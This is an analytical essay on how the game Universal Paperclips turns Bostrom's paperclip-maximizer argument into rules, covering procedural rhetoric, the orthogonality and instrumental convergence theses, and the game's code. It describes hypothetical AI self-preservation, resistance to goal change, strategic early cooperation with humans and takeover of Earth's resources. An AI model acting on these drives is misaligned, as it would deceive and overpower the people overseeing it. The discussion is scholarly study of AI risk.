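# Playing as an optimizing AI: procedural rhetoric and what such games teach or misteach about AI risk

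## How rules can persuade, and the AI argument at issue

In *Universal Paperclips*, a browser game Frank Lantz released in 2017, the player is an artificial intelligence whose task is to make paperclips. At first, each click of a button turns an inch of wire into one clip, but automatic clippers soon make most of them. Hours later, the player releases a fleet of "HypnoDrones", all of Earth's resources become available for making clips, and customers no longer matter. Schmalzer (2019) notes in *The Ontology of Incremental Games* that it is unclear exactly what has happened to humanity at this point, because the screen shows only what bears on paperclips. The player continues until there is nothing left in the universe to convert.

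Lantz made the game in response to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a paperclip maximizer, a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. After some hours of acting out this worst case, the player may have learned something about AI, but it isn't obvious what. The game contains hardly any argument in words, so whatever the player learned came from prices, rates and buttons, and rules can leave people with a false idea as easily as a true one. To work out what the game teaches, we need to understand how rules persuade people and what argument Lantz turned into rules.

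### Procedural rhetoric

In *Persuasive Games* (2007), Ian Bogost, who designs and studies games, called this kind of persuasion procedural rhetoric. He defined it, in a phrase Matt King quotes in *Procedural Rhetorics*, as "the art of persuasion through rule-based representations and interactions", as opposed to speech, writing or pictures. The rules can represent a mechanical process, like an engine, or a social one, like a court or a high school. An article can describe such a process, while a game contains a working model of it that the player has to run.

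The designer starts with a real system and writes code that reproduces part of its behaviour. Bogost, in a short essay also titled *Persuasive Games*, uses football as an example. One designer might build a game about coaching strategy and another a game about the duties of a single defensive lineman, so the designers have expressed different views of what matters in football before anyone has played. The player tries different actions, learns which ones succeed, and forms an idea of how the modelled system works. Players also bring their own ideas about that system. Bogost locates the expressive power of games in the gap between the game's model and the player's, and he thinks a good procedural argument should seem strange enough to make the player think about it.

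He compares the player's part in this to the enthymeme, an old rhetorical device in which the speaker leaves out one proposition of an argument for the audience to fill in. In "Socrates is a man, so he will die," the listener adds that all men die. People seldom dispute a premise they have just supplied themselves, and in a game the player supplies it by playing.

*The McDonald's Videogame*, a satire by the Italian art collective Molleindustria, persuades through its rules. The player runs the pasture, slaughterhouse, restaurant and head office at once. Grazing land is limited, and getting more of it means bribing a governor or bulldozing rainforest. Removing diseased cows cuts supply and therefore profit. Head office can buy off campaigners and health officers who complain. Bogost (2008) writes in *The Rhetoric of Video Games* that nobody succeeds in the long run without growth hormones,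 pressure on poor countries' governments, and lobbying. Other abuses, such as destroying villages, are very tempting but bring in little. The player tries to run a clean company, watches it fail, and concludes that fast food corrupts the people who run it, without Molleindustria having to say so.

The player supplies two claims here, that corruption pays inside the game and that real fast-food companies work under the same constraints. Play can confirm only the first, because Molleindustria decided how much pasture there would be. A player who masters the game has learned Molleindustria's model, but whether they have also learned about McDonald's depends on whether that model is accurate.

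Bogost would not regard this as a defect. In a passage King quotes, he says that games make meaning by "selectively modeling appropriate elements" of the world, and a game that modelled everything would make no point. But the selection can misfire, as it did in *Rhetorical Peaks*, a game King helped develop for writing classes at the University of Texas. One quest was meant to teach *ethos*, the speaker's credibility. The player had to win the trust of a raven in a damaged forest, and did so by putting on an outfit that suggested concern for the environment. The designers meant to show that credibility matters, but their rule made it a matter of wearing the right clothes. King points out that some ravens "might trust you less for faking it."

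In *Simulation versus Narrative* (2003), the game scholar Gonzalo Frasca imagines a strategy game about organising a strike. Zola's novel *Germinal* shows one strike that fails, and a Ken Loach film about janitors shows one that succeeds, but the designer of a strike game can set the odds of success. By including or leaving out a rule that plants a saboteur among the workers, the designer expresses a belief about how likely such a strike is to succeed. Frasca observes that this belief is hard to spot because it is built into the rules and never stated. Discussing Frasca, the lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Introduction to Videogame Studies* (2011) add that designers need not supply a goal, but that any goal they do supply encourages whatever it rewards. In a game about a maximizer, the goal is probably the rule that most strongly expresses the designer's view, because the player can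 choose how to make paperclips but can't decide that there are enough.

A player who doubts a game about the fast-food business can look up the real business, but Bostrom's machine is hypothetical. A better precedent may be *Spore*, Will Wright's game about life growing from a microbe to a spacefaring civilisation. Bogost, writing before its release, reports that Wright wanted it to advance a theory in astrobiology that advanced civilisations carry life from planet to planet. Players can learn what the theory claims by playing the game rather than reading an explanation. But playing gives them no evidence that the theory is true, and the same goes for any game built on a thought experiment.

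### System, guise and the incremental game

The rules are only part of a game, though so far they have stood for the whole. Schmalzer borrows a distinction from the game scholar Jonas Linderoth between a game's system, meaning its rules and mechanics, and its guise, the fiction laid over them. In *Super Mario Bros.* the system includes the code for gravity and collisions, and the guise is a plumber in a magical kingdom full of dangerous turtles. The guise shapes how the player interprets the system.

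*Universal Paperclips* belongs to a genre with very little guise, the incremental game, also called a clicker or idle game. Schmalzer takes his definition from the designer Alexander King, who lists three features:

1. The game has at least one currency or number.
2. The number goes up at a set rate, with little or no effort from the player.
3. The player can spend it to make it go up faster.

In Tyler Glaiel's *Number* (2013), a figure rises, and the player does little except spend some of it to make it rise faster, then wait. *Cookie Clicker*, from the same year, is more elaborate but has a similar loop, in which the number counts cookies and the player buys farms, mines and factories. Alfie Bown, a critic whom Schmalzer cites, reads it as mocking how capitalism organises people's time.

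This complicates any claim about what an incremental game teaches. The loop of accumulating, reinvesting and accumulating faster is standard in the genre. A critic finds a point about capitalism in it when the number counts cookies, but the point seems to concern AI when the number counts paperclips and the player is a computer. Someone who learns the loop from *Universal Paperclips* has learned how incremental games work, and needs the theme to turn that into a lesson about AI. *Proceduralist Readings*, an essay on interpreting games, concludes from cases where a change of theme changes the interpretation that meaning in games "doesn't come from a single place". Critics of proceduralism, the view that a game's meaning lies mainly in its rules, go further and argue that the meaning comes mostly from players. Klabbers, reviewing Bogost's book, had already warned of a tension between the designer's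 message and the meaning that players construct.

Still, the system and the fiction of *Universal Paperclips* fit together more closely than in most games. Mario's kingdom hides the fact that the player is dealing with software. Here the character is also software, and Schmalzer interprets the bare columns of figures as the machine's own representation of its world, containing only what helps it make clips. If any incremental game can carry an argument about AI in its system as well as its fiction, this one is a good candidate.

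### The argument about AI

The thought experiment appears in two places in Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and the two passages make different points. Bostrom is first listing ways in which a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field, would differ from other inventions. One of them is that its motives need not resemble ours. It could have a completely arbitrary sole goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. Later he turns to risks, and the paperclips come back as the result of an accident. Well-meaning programmers make a mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine starts turning first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. (He writes of manufacturing facilities. The universe made entirely of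 finished clips is Lantz's ending.)

Between the two passages, Bostrom explains why the machine would not change its goal. An agent judges its options by the goals it has now. If its top goal is X, and turning itself into something that wants Y would make X less likely, it has a reason not to change. This reasoning may not apply to humans, because they often have no identifiable top goal. The 2003 paper spends only half a sentence on the step from wanting paperclips to taking over the planet. Bostrom (2012) later made the fuller case in *The Superintelligent Will*, where he named and defended two theses.

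The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. This definition is his answer to the objection that a truly intelligent being would notice how pointless paperclips are. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner, and planning is what makes a machine powerful. Bostrom adds some weak constraints. A very simple system may have no room for complicated motives, for example, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also stresses that the thesis concerns what is possible in principle, so it does not imply that engineers would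 find it easy to give a machine the goal they intended.

On its own, orthogonality would make a superintelligence merely unpredictable. The instrumental convergence thesis makes it partly predictable again. It holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same subgoals, because those subgoals help with nearly everything. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro opened up the topic in 2008 under the name "basic AI drives", and Bostrom credits him with the underlying idea. The standard list is Bostrom's:

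- Self-preservation, since an agent that still exists next year can do more for its goal next year.
- Goal-content integrity, or keeping one's present final goals, for the reason already given.
- Cognitive enhancement, because better reasoning leads to better decisions.
- Technological perfection, meaning more efficient ways of turning inputs into whatever the agent values.
- Resource acquisition, because matter, energy, space and time serve almost any project.

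A semi-formal version appears in Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article in an online reference work. Let $U_k$ be a function that scores outcomes, one for each possible goal $k$, and let the agent choose from the set $\Pi$ the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected score. Let $X$ be some class of policies, for instance all those that involve gathering more resources. Then $X$ is convergent if, for most goals $k$,

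$$\underset{\pi \in \Pi}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}[\,U_k \mid \pi\,] \in X.$$

Arbital sets "most" at 90 per cent of a large collection of simple goals, and acknowledges that the figure is arbitrary. $U_k$ need not mention $X$. Everyone on an aeroplane has a ticket, for example, but only because they wanted to get somewhere. A subgoal must also be better than the alternatives, not just better than doing nothing. Paying $20,000 for a flight to San Francisco would get the traveller there, but it fails this condition if a $400 flight would too.

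Together, the two theses imply that a superintelligence could be dangerous without malice. One whose only goal is to make paperclips has, in many situations, a reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove threats to itself and its goal. Humans could be threats, and Bostrom observes in a footnote that they are certainly physical resources. Good behaviour early on would not prove much, because the machine might cooperate only as long as doing so yields more paperclips. Even a modest goal may not help. An agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips could, after making them, keep acquiring equipment to recheck the count, provided this sacrifices nothing it values.

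Proponents of the argument acknowledge its limits. Bostrom says that an agent without technology that makes expansion easy may not find it worth the resources, and that rivals of similar power complicate matters in ways nobody fully understands. Arbital describes convergence as a default across possible goals, with exceptions. The argument is about the space of possible agents and does not predict what any particular laboratory will build.

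### Understanding, believing and feeling

A game could help a player understand, believe or feel this argument, which are three separate effects. A player understands it if they can explain why a machine that makes paperclips would seek more computing power, and can work out unaided that a machine for counting the grains of sand on a beach would too. They believe it if they now think that advanced AI systems are likely to behave this way. They feel it if, for an hour or so, they felt the need for more clips themselves.

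A player can understand a game's argument without believing it, as one of Bogost's own designs illustrates. In 2004 the Republicans in the Illinois House commissioned him to make *Take Back Illinois*, a game about their policies. In the part on medical malpractice, the player must raise public health to a target before the year runs out. In the game, high limits on the damages that courts can award keep insurance expensive, which drives doctors out of the state. Players therefore have to lower the limits to win, whether or not they agree with the policy. Bogost denies that this brainwashes anyone. He says the player gains an understanding of the position "for further inquiry, agreement, or disapproval".

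That is a designer's account of his own work, and Bogost offers no test of what players took away from it. His other evidence for understanding comes from one child, his five-year-old son. While playing the village game *Animal Crossing*, the boy worked out that more possessions needed a bigger house, that a bigger house meant more debt, and that the extra space invited more possessions. Bogost allows that players might respond to the same model by embracing consumerism or by questioning it. Yet he also claims that games can change people's positions on social questions, which is a claim about belief and needs different evidence from a claim about understanding.

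Players can feel the pull of what a game criticises without noticing the criticism. In 2010 Bogost released *Cow Clicker*, a parody of the Facebook games that he thought preyed on compulsive behaviour. The player gets a cow, clicks on it, and can click again six hours later. Schmalzer reports that it drew over 50,000 players in its first few months and that many of them played it without irony. Those players felt the pull that Bogost wanted to expose but missed his criticism of it.

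Lantz's strongest claim for *Universal Paperclips*, in a remark quoted by Schmalzer, is that a player drawn into an addictive game learns at first hand what it is to be "fully compelled by an arbitrary goal". That may be true, but Bostrom's complaint about Omohundro's word "drive" applies here too. The word suggests an urge that willpower can sometimes resist, and instrumental goals need not involve one. Most adults file a tax return, which serves many of their other goals, but nobody has a drive to file one. A player who buys one more upgrade at two in the morning feels an urge, whereas the machine in Bostrom's argument would buy it only because it expected the upgrade to lead to more paperclips.

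## What the rules of Universal Paperclips say

Much of what *Universal Paperclips* implies about AI is in its list of upgrades and prices, which would be the same for a player acting on an urge and a machine acting on a calculation. Anyone can read the code in a browser because Lantz wrote the game in plain JavaScript, partly to learn the language. *2017*, an essay in the series 50 Years of Text Games, reports that his wife Hilary Lantz, a software designer, worked out the equations for the game's growth curves, and that the designer Bennett Foddy made the display for its battles. Other people have since altered the code. One copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and demonstrations, calls the paperclips "models" and changes many names and prices, but much of Lantz's structure is still visible.

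### Stage one: a business that needs Trust

The game opens with a count of zero and a button for making one clip. Schmalzer compares this stage with *Lemonade Stand*, a 1979 computer game about running a child's drinks stall. Its opening text begins with "Hi!" and tells players that they are in charge of a stall in a small town. Lantz's game has only a short welcome after the symbol ">", the command prompt in DOS operating systems. Little else at this point suggests that the player isn't a human manager.

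50 Years of Text Games reproduces an early screen in which the player has made 37 clips, sold eight at 25 cents each for $2.00, and still has 29. A lower price or more marketing raises demand, and the income buys wire and AutoClippers. The large number at the top of the screen, here 37, counts clips made whether or not they sell, so customers matter only because they pay for more wire and machines.

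Computing power is a separate resource. The player's processors generate "operations", which the player uses to complete projects, such as a 25 per cent improvement to the AutoClippers for 750 operations. To add processors or memory, the player needs Trust, a score that represents how far humans will let the machine grow.

Players at first earn Trust by making paperclips. The player-written Universal Paperclips Wiki lists the early thresholds as 3,000, 5,000, 8,000 and 13,000 clips. These follow the Fibonacci sequence in thousands, so each threshold is about 62 per cent higher than the last. A player who relied on production alone would reach 10 Trust at 89,000 clips, 20 at about 11 million, and 35 at 14.9 billion.

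Favours to humanity earn Trust much more quickly. A cure for male pattern baldness takes 20,000 operations and earns 20 Trust. World peace takes 30,000 operations plus 15,000 "yomi", a currency the player earns by running game-theory tournaments, and earns only 12 Trust. These amounts suggest what motivates the machine. As far as the game shows, both projects really do help people, but the rules reward the player only with Trust, so world peace is the worse deal. In the code of the Hugging Face copy, the project that replaces the baldness cure also improves the odds that the player's stock market investments will gain.

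According to the Universal Paperclips Wiki, projects offer 66 Trust in all, almost half of it from the baldness cure and world peace. Afterwards the player can buy more Trust with money through a repeatable project called "Another Token of Goodwill".

Meanwhile, the marketing upgrades get stranger. A "Catchy Jingle" doubles marketing's effectiveness. "Hypno Harmonics", which influences consumers with "neuro-resonant frequencies", costs 7,500 operations and one point of Trust. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Paperclips is a scary clicker game about an ambitious AI* reports that this upgrade made marketing five times more effective and that demand reached 886 per cent. In the Hugging Face copy, both upgrades have new names and multiply the same variable, `marketingEffectiveness`, so hypnosis affects sales in the same way as a jingle, only more strongly.

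The HypnoDrones come next, described as "autonomous aerial brand ambassadors", and releasing them ends the stage. In the copy's code, the equivalent project stays hidden until the player has bought the replacement for Hypno Harmonics. If Lantz's original works the same way, a first-time player can't have been planning a takeover while curing baldness. The player cooperates because Trust allows more processors, and later finds the takeover among the upgrades. In Bostrom's argument, by contrast, an AI's early cooperation can be strategic.

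Lantz doesn't seem to have expected players to give up computing power. In a TouchArcade forum post that appears to be his, the writer says he hadn't really considered that players might "unspend" all their Trust before releasing the drones, because it "seemed unlikely behavior".

### A line of code about computing power

Each time the player adds a processor, the game runs this line from the original code, which 50 Years of Text Games prints:

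```javascript
creativitySpeed = Math.log10(processors) * Math.pow(processors,1.1) + processors-1;
```

Creativity is the resource that idle operations produce once the player has unlocked it, and it pays for some of the more inventive projects. With $p$ processors, it builds up at a speed of

$$c(p) = p^{1.1}\log_{10}p + p - 1.$$

| Processors | Creativity speed | Speed per processor |
|---:|---:|---:|
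| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 21.6 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 416 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 6,985 | 7.0 |

Going from 10 processors to 100 multiplies creativity by nineteen, and going from 100 to 1,000 multiplies it by about seventeen. The multiplier for each further tenfold increase keeps falling towards 12.6, which is $10^{1.1}$. Because it always stays above ten, each processor produces more creativity in a bigger machine than in a smaller one.

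This implies that computing power has increasing returns. A designer who believed in diminishing returns could have made creativity grow with the square root of $p$, so that a hundred times the hardware gave ten times the creativity, and still had an incremental game. The player sees only a message that creativity per second has gone up. As in Frasca's strike game, the designer's belief is expressed in a formula that few players will read. Hilary Lantz may also have chosen the exponent to keep the game moving, without intending a forecast about AI, but players would experience the same acceleration.

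The formula alone doesn't produce an intelligence explosion. Creativity leads to projects that earn Trust, Trust allows more processors, and more processors produce more creativity. In stage one, this self-improvement loop therefore depends on human approval, and the humans could in principle break it by withholding Trust. In the game they never do, because Trust rises automatically when the player passes a threshold or completes the right project.

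### Stage two: the Earth as wire

The loop continues after the HypnoDrones are released, but the code that adds a processor switches to a different resource. The player can add a processor if they have either Trust or "swarm gifts", and a variable named `humanFlag` determines which one the purchase uses up. When human control has ended, `humanFlag` equals 0 and the processor uses up one swarm gift.

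Swarm gifts come from the player's own drones. According to the Universal Paperclips Wiki, a slider divides the drones between "Work" and "Think". Drones that think produce more and better gifts, but they stop gathering matter and making wire. The wait for a gift ranges from less than a minute to more than two days, depending on the swarm's size and the slider's position. The machine no longer needs anyone's permission to become more intelligent, but it has to give up some current output to do so.

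Harvester drones now collect matter, wire drones turn it into wire, factories turn the wire into clips, and solar farms power the rest. The player pays for all these machines in clips. In one screen in 50 Years of Text Games, the player has made 97.7 quadrillion clips but has only 16.8 quadrillion left to spend, because most of the others have gone into machinery. The next factory costs 22 quadrillion. A maximizer that refused to spend any clips could not progress at this stage, so the player learns to treat clips as capital as well as the final goal.

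The same screen lists 5.9 octillion grams of available matter, roughly the mass of the Earth. The figure must therefore include the oceans, the cities and everyone in them, though the screen has no separate entry for any of these. The drones are collecting 4.8 quadrillion grams a second. At that rate the planet would last about 39,000 years, so a player who wants to finish has to keep building drones to speed up collection.

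Growth runs into obstacles. On the screen just described, each of the 18 factories uses 200 megawatts and each of the 3,356 drones uses one. A solar farm supplies only 50, so a player who adds factories without farms runs short of power. A reviewer in Vice found "bottlenecks, troughs and plateaus" throughout the game and noted that poor choices can leave a player waiting for days. The reviewer took this as a departure from the runaway growth that believers in a technological singularity predict. But the obstacles are all technical, and they slow the player down without making it a worse idea to continue.

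### Stage three: probes that drift

When the Earth is used up, the player launches self-replicating probes. According to one player's notes, titled *Universal Paperclips* after the game, a player needs at most 70,000 operations in stage one, 120,000 in stage two and 150,000 in stage three. Taking the universe therefore requires only about twice as many operations as getting past humanity, although the number of clips grows by dozens of orders of magnitude. In this model, the machine finishes the hard part of its thinking early.

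Probes have their own Trust score, which the player raises with yomi and divides among eight settings, including speed, exploration, self-replication, protection from hazards and, later, combat. In stage one, humans gave Trust to the player, who now gives it to the probes. More Trust makes the probes more capable, but some then succumb to "value drift", meaning they stop pursuing paperclips and turn against the player.

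On one screen from partway through this stage, the player has launched 2,385 probes by hand, and these have produced 77.6 octillion descendants. The player has lost 8.8 octillion probes to hazards, 5.9 octillion to value drift, and a little over one octillion to combat, and has still explored less than 0.01% of the universe.

The maximizer has a control problem of its own and loses about one probe in thirteen to changed goals. Bostrom's reasoning suggests that a machine would take great care to prevent this, since probes with other goals will use matter for something else. But none of the eight probe settings controls loyalty. The player can protect the probes from dust and radiation but cannot check or repair their goals, and holding back Trust makes the probes weaker. The rules make drift a continuing result of expansion, and the player deals with it by outnumbering and outfighting the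 "Drifters" in battles shown as tiny moving dots.

### The two endings

Games in this genre normally have no end, but Lantz gave his universe a fixed amount of matter, enough for 30 septendecillion clips (a three followed by 55 zeros). The TouchArcade post describes the original vision as an attempt to avoid a "lifestyle" game that people play for weeks until they get bored or forget it.

Once the Drifters are beaten and the matter is gone, a message from the "Emperor of Drift" appears in the list that normally shows upgrades. It begins, "We speak to you from deep inside yourself." The Emperor points out that the player has run out of purpose and offers exile to a new world, where there will be clips to make again. In return, the Drifters keep what remains of this one. A player who accepts restarts the game with a small bonus, in either another universe or a simulation. The Hugging Face copy's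 interface has a counter for each.

Vice interprets acceptance as violating an agent's drive to protect its goal from change. That seems doubtful, because the exile goes on making paperclips, though they are in a different universe and may not be real. A maximizer that cared about clips in every universe might well accept, since a new universe should yield far more of them than the remains of the old one. A maximizer that cared only about clips in this universe would refuse, and so might one that placed no value on simulated clips. Lantz's rules don't specify which kind of maximizer the player is.

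If the player refuses, the Drifters disappear and the only matter left is the machine. The player dismantles the drones, factories and processing equipment one by one, and the panels on the screen vanish in turn. At the end, only 92 inches of wire and the original button remain. The player clicks until the wire is gone, which some players found unexpectedly moving.

Here the game reverses self-preservation, and the Vice reviewer concludes that the basic AI drives have "outlived their use". The reversal still fits Bostrom's argument, in which self-preservation is a means to the goal. If there will be no wire next year, a machine whose only goal is to make clips should turn itself into clips. Lantz's machine is certain of its count, unlike the agent that might keep rechecking its 32 paperclips.

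JavaScript stores whole numbers exactly only up to about nine quadrillion, and beyond that it keeps just the leading digits. Adding a single clip to 30 septendecillion therefore leaves the stored number unchanged. 50 Years of Text Games reports that Lantz had to write code that overwrites individual characters in the displayed count to make the final clicks register.

### Which subgoals have rules

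The table compares the game's mechanics with Bostrom's convergent subgoals. It adds a subgoal that isn't on his list, gaining trust in order to spend it, because Trust is the main way to get computing power in stage one.

| Subgoal | Rules in the game | How well they represent it |
|---|---|---|
| Resource acquisition | Income buys wire. Later, drones and probes turn the Earth and then the universe into wire. | Strongly. More matter always allows more clips. |
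| Cognitive enhancement (self-improvement) | The player adds processors and memory, and creativity grows faster than hardware. | Strongly, though human Trust limits it in stage one. |
| Technological perfection | Projects raise the output of AutoClippers and the wire in each spool. | Strongly. |
| Gaining trust in order to spend it | Output, favours and gifts earn Trust, which permits more processors and pays for some projects. | Strongly as an incentive, weakly as deception. The player has no need to hide anything. |
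| Goal-content integrity (resistance to goal change) | Probes drift and the player fights them. | Weakly. Nobody tries to change the player's own goal. |
| Self-preservation | Probes need protection from hazards and enemies. In one ending the player dismantles the machine. | Hardly at all for the machine itself, then reversed. |

The game is best at showing subgoals that involve getting more of something, as one would expect of an incremental game. Lantz needed only to apply the genre's usual loop of accumulation to matter and processors. Self-preservation and resistance to goal change both require an opponent who wants to switch the machine off or rewrite its goal. Bostrom's superintelligence would resist such an opponent, but none appears in the game. The player's goal is secure because the main button only ever makes paperclips.

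### What the screen leaves out

The interface code of the Hugging Face copy contains nearly every figure that can appear during play, from the price of marketing to the power stored in battery towers. It has no figure for population, health or anything else that people might value for its own sake. Public demand comes closest, but it measures people only as buyers. The game would show a demand of 30,000 per cent only as a number, while a Vice article imagines the economy behind it, with paperclip jewellery and paperclip houses.

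The machine's own parts get far more attention. Three lines record the probes lost to hazards, drift and combat. The code labels them `hazardBodyCount`, `driftBodyCount` and `combatBodyCount`, but there is no body count for humans. The drone swarm also has a status line and buttons for feeding, teaching and entertaining it.

The game also has no human resistance. The player can buy rival companies. The supervisors provide Trust, and a player who runs out of both wire and money can beg them for supplies, which in the Hugging Face copy uses up one point of Trust and prevents bankruptcy. No engineer investigates the hypnosis project, and no government responds to the drones. The only enemies are the Drifters, which came from the player's own probes.

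People don't appear on screen in the later stages of the game. This could mean that the machine doesn't bother to keep track of them, as Schmalzer's interpretation suggests, or that they can no longer do anything that affects it, which is a much stronger claim. Lantz could have conveyed the first without the second by giving humans some hidden power to act, so that factories occasionally shut down for reasons the screen didn't explain. The player would then have learned that ignoring people has consequences. Under the actual rules, ignoring them never hurts the player, so it is easy to absorb both claims while noticing only the first.

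The reworked copy does have one plain statement of what happens to humanity, on a disabled button that players won't see. The button is labeled "Destroy all Humans" and runs a function called `cheatHypno`. It is among other disabled buttons for testing the game, next to ones for free money and free Trust. The label may be Lantz's or a later editor's.

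## The view that playing the maximizer teaches instrumental convergence

Since the rules of *Universal Paperclips* reward the player for getting more matter and more processors, players might well come away understanding why a machine would acquire them. Lantz didn't start with that aim. In Y Combinator's podcast interview *Frank Lantz* (2018), he says he set out to make a clicker game because he thought people underrated the genre, and only then thought of paperclips as a theme. It seemed "a perfect fit" because these games can be so addictive. An intelligent person spends hours raising a number that has no value outside the game, much as Bostrom's very intelligent machine pursues a worthless goal.

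When the game came out, Lantz wrote in an email quoted in GamesBeat's *This clicker game lets you take over the world with paper clips* that players learn firsthand how it feels to be a "disembodied intelligence that is ruthlessly pursuing an arbitrary goal". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has long argued that superintelligent AI would be dangerous, made a similar claim in *Wired*. 50 Years of Text Games quotes him as saying that the game excels at making people understand what it is like to be something "very, very, very not human". He also told *Wired* that the game's basic picture of superintelligence is probably right, because its AI is strategic and holds back the HypnoDrones until it is ready. But a first-time player may not know the drones are coming, so this describes the game's AI better than it describes the player.

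These remarks mostly concern the orthogonality thesis. A player who cares intensely about paperclips for an evening has felt how an intelligent agent can have a silly goal. To learn instrumental convergence, the player must also see that the silly goal leads to the same subgoals as a sensible one. Lantz comes closer to that idea in PCGamesInsider.biz's *Going where no clicker game has gone before*, where he calls the game "playable philosophy". He says he knew from the start that the player would do amazing things for the human keepers, such as curing cancer, purely as a means to an end, and would abandon them as soon as possible.

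The reviewer in Vice argues that people who play games already know Omohundro's drives, because these are how players improve their results in anything from *Civilization* to *Kim Kardashian: Hollywood*. If so, experienced players have found themselves saving, upgrading and expanding for most of the many unrelated goals they have pursued, an experience no single game could give them. *Universal Paperclips* would then show them where this habit leads when nothing stops it.

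### Wanting paperclips for a few hours

All this assumes that players in some sense really want paperclips. *Précis of Games*, by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, offers a theory of how they could. Nguyen argues that games are an art form whose medium is agency. The designer decides what players will be able to do and, through the scoring system, what they will try to do. Players adopt these goals for a while. Nguyen calls games a "library of agencies", so someone who plays chess and then poker has tried two ways of being an agent.

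Playing the game would teach instrumental convergence only if players were absorbed in it. Nguyen writes in *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), in a passage quoted in Carrigan's *It's all in the game though, right?* (2023), that the goal must "phenomenally engulf us" if the game's thrills and threats are to affect us, and that players must put their larger purposes out of mind. During play, then, paperclips serve as something like a final end. Even a player who opened the game to relax chooses between a factory and a solar farm by asking which will lead to more clips. Bostrom's machine has the same structure of motives, in which everything except the final goal matters only as a means.

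In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky imagines an alien credibly offering people a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip they make. People would have no special intellectual difficulty working out how to make a lot of paperclips. This shows that humans can plan for paperclips, though they would be doing it for the money. Players of Lantz's game want the clips without being paid for them.

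A player's temporary end differs from a maximizer's final goal. The philosopher Camp, discussing Nguyen's theory, calls such ends disposable because players can drop them without significant damage to their lasting values or identity. A player can abandon the game's goal by closing the browser tab, whereas Bostrom's machine would resist any attempt to remove its goal. Playing is therefore a poor way to learn why an agent would protect its goals, even if it is a good way to learn why an agent would want resources.

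Many players also care more about the struggle than the result. Suppose the opening screen had a second button that made all 30 septendecillion clips at once. A maximizer would press it immediately, but many players would avoid it, or press it and feel that they had missed the game.

The review *Games*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, doubts that players adopt and drop agencies, and suggests that they add new actions and reactions to the one agency they have always had. This may not matter much for instrumental convergence, since the player has still reasoned from wanting clips to wanting processors. It matters more for Yudkowsky's claim about the game, because a player who remains the same agent has not been anything very inhuman.

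### Thinking like the computer

Schmalzer argues that playing changes how people think, building on the critic Ted Friedman's idea that games make players "think like a computer". Code is inflexible, so players have to adapt to it, and they come to respond almost as automatically as the computer does. In *Universal Paperclips* the player and the computer character also follow one rule, to make paperclips, and Schmalzer concludes that both become the maximizer.

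Schmalzer explains this with Natasha Dow Schüll's research on slot machine gamblers. They use the term "machine zone" for a trance in which their worries and even their awareness of their bodies fade, and the machine seems to play by itself. Schmalzer finds a similar effortless rhythm in incremental games. The numbers rise faster and faster until constant excitement feels normal. The player has less and less to do, and the count keeps rising when they walk away from the computer, still thinking about the game. By then it is hard to say whether the player or the computer is in control.

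This is a plausible account of compulsion, but instrumental convergence isn't about compulsion. Schmalzer compares gamblers who play until their money is gone with a maximizer that continues until the universe is gone. But gamblers in the machine zone use up their resources to keep playing, while a maximizer accumulates them to get more of whatever it maximizes. A trance may even keep players from learning the concept. Friedman describes the computer-like state as a "blank hum" that replaces conscious thought, and a player in that state is unlikely to work out why almost any goal would call for more processors.

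Players may learn more when something goes wrong. The Vice reviewer notes that a player can raise demand beyond what they can supply, causing shortages that cut income. Subgoals such as raising demand and making money keep changing in importance, and one that used to help can start to hinder. Later the game replaces all of these subgoals at once. A player whose marketing has backfired has to ask what it was for, and if they answer that it was only a way to make more clips, they have understood what an instrumental goal is.

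In the Y Combinator interview, Lantz describes a "double movement" in which the player first becomes absorbed in the game, then leans back and wonders what else in their life is like this. His examples are checking a bank account and Twitter, so the reflection he imagines is about the player's own habits and may never extend to AI. When the interviewer asked whether the average player takes away such lessons, Lantz replied that he might be describing "something that's not really happening", though it was what he wanted from games.

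### From paperclips to any goal

Suppose a player does lean back and think about AI. To get from their own play to instrumental convergence, they would have to reason roughly like this:

1. I wanted something arbitrary.
2. Because I wanted it, I went after resources.
3. Almost any other goal would have led me to do the same.
4. An AI with such a goal would do it too.

Players may not even want the arbitrary thing for its own sake. Rock Paper Shotgun's reviewer took on the machine's role, writing "I am just a computer" and explaining that the player, as the machine, doesn't care about outside circumstances. But according to Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk*, after a few hours the player feels more like an amateur researcher lending an AI some processing power so that it can rehearse a possible extinction. A player who feels this way wants to see what the AI will do, while others may mainly want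 to find out what the next upgrade is. For these players, making paperclips is a means of satisfying their curiosity.

It is also hard to know whether a player sought resources because they served the goal. One player might buy a processor because the button has lit up, and buttons in games are usually worth pressing. Another might buy it because processors produce operations, which are needed for projects that speed up production. Both could finish with the same number of clips, but only the second could explain why a paperclip machine would acquire computing power.

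*Universal Paperclips* gives the player only one goal, while the core of instrumental convergence is the claim that expansion would also serve almost any other goal. But a player can ask what made expansion worthwhile and check whether it had anything to do with paperclips. This can work in the same way that a proof about one triangle covers every triangle if it uses nothing peculiar to the one in the drawing, though the reasoning is easier to follow with a simpler set of rules.

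Suppose a player starts with one machine that makes one clip a second. A new machine costs 100 clips, and the player wants to have as many clips as possible after 1,000 seconds. A player who never buys a machine ends with 1,000 clips. Another player spends every clip on machines as soon as it is made. If they can buy fractions of a machine, the number of machines $M$ grows by 1 per cent a second:

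$$\frac{dM}{dt} = \frac{M}{100}, \qquad M(t) = e^{t/100}.$$

If this player stops buying after $t$ seconds and saves everything from then on, the final number of clips is

$$S(t) = (1000 - t)\,e^{t/100}.$$

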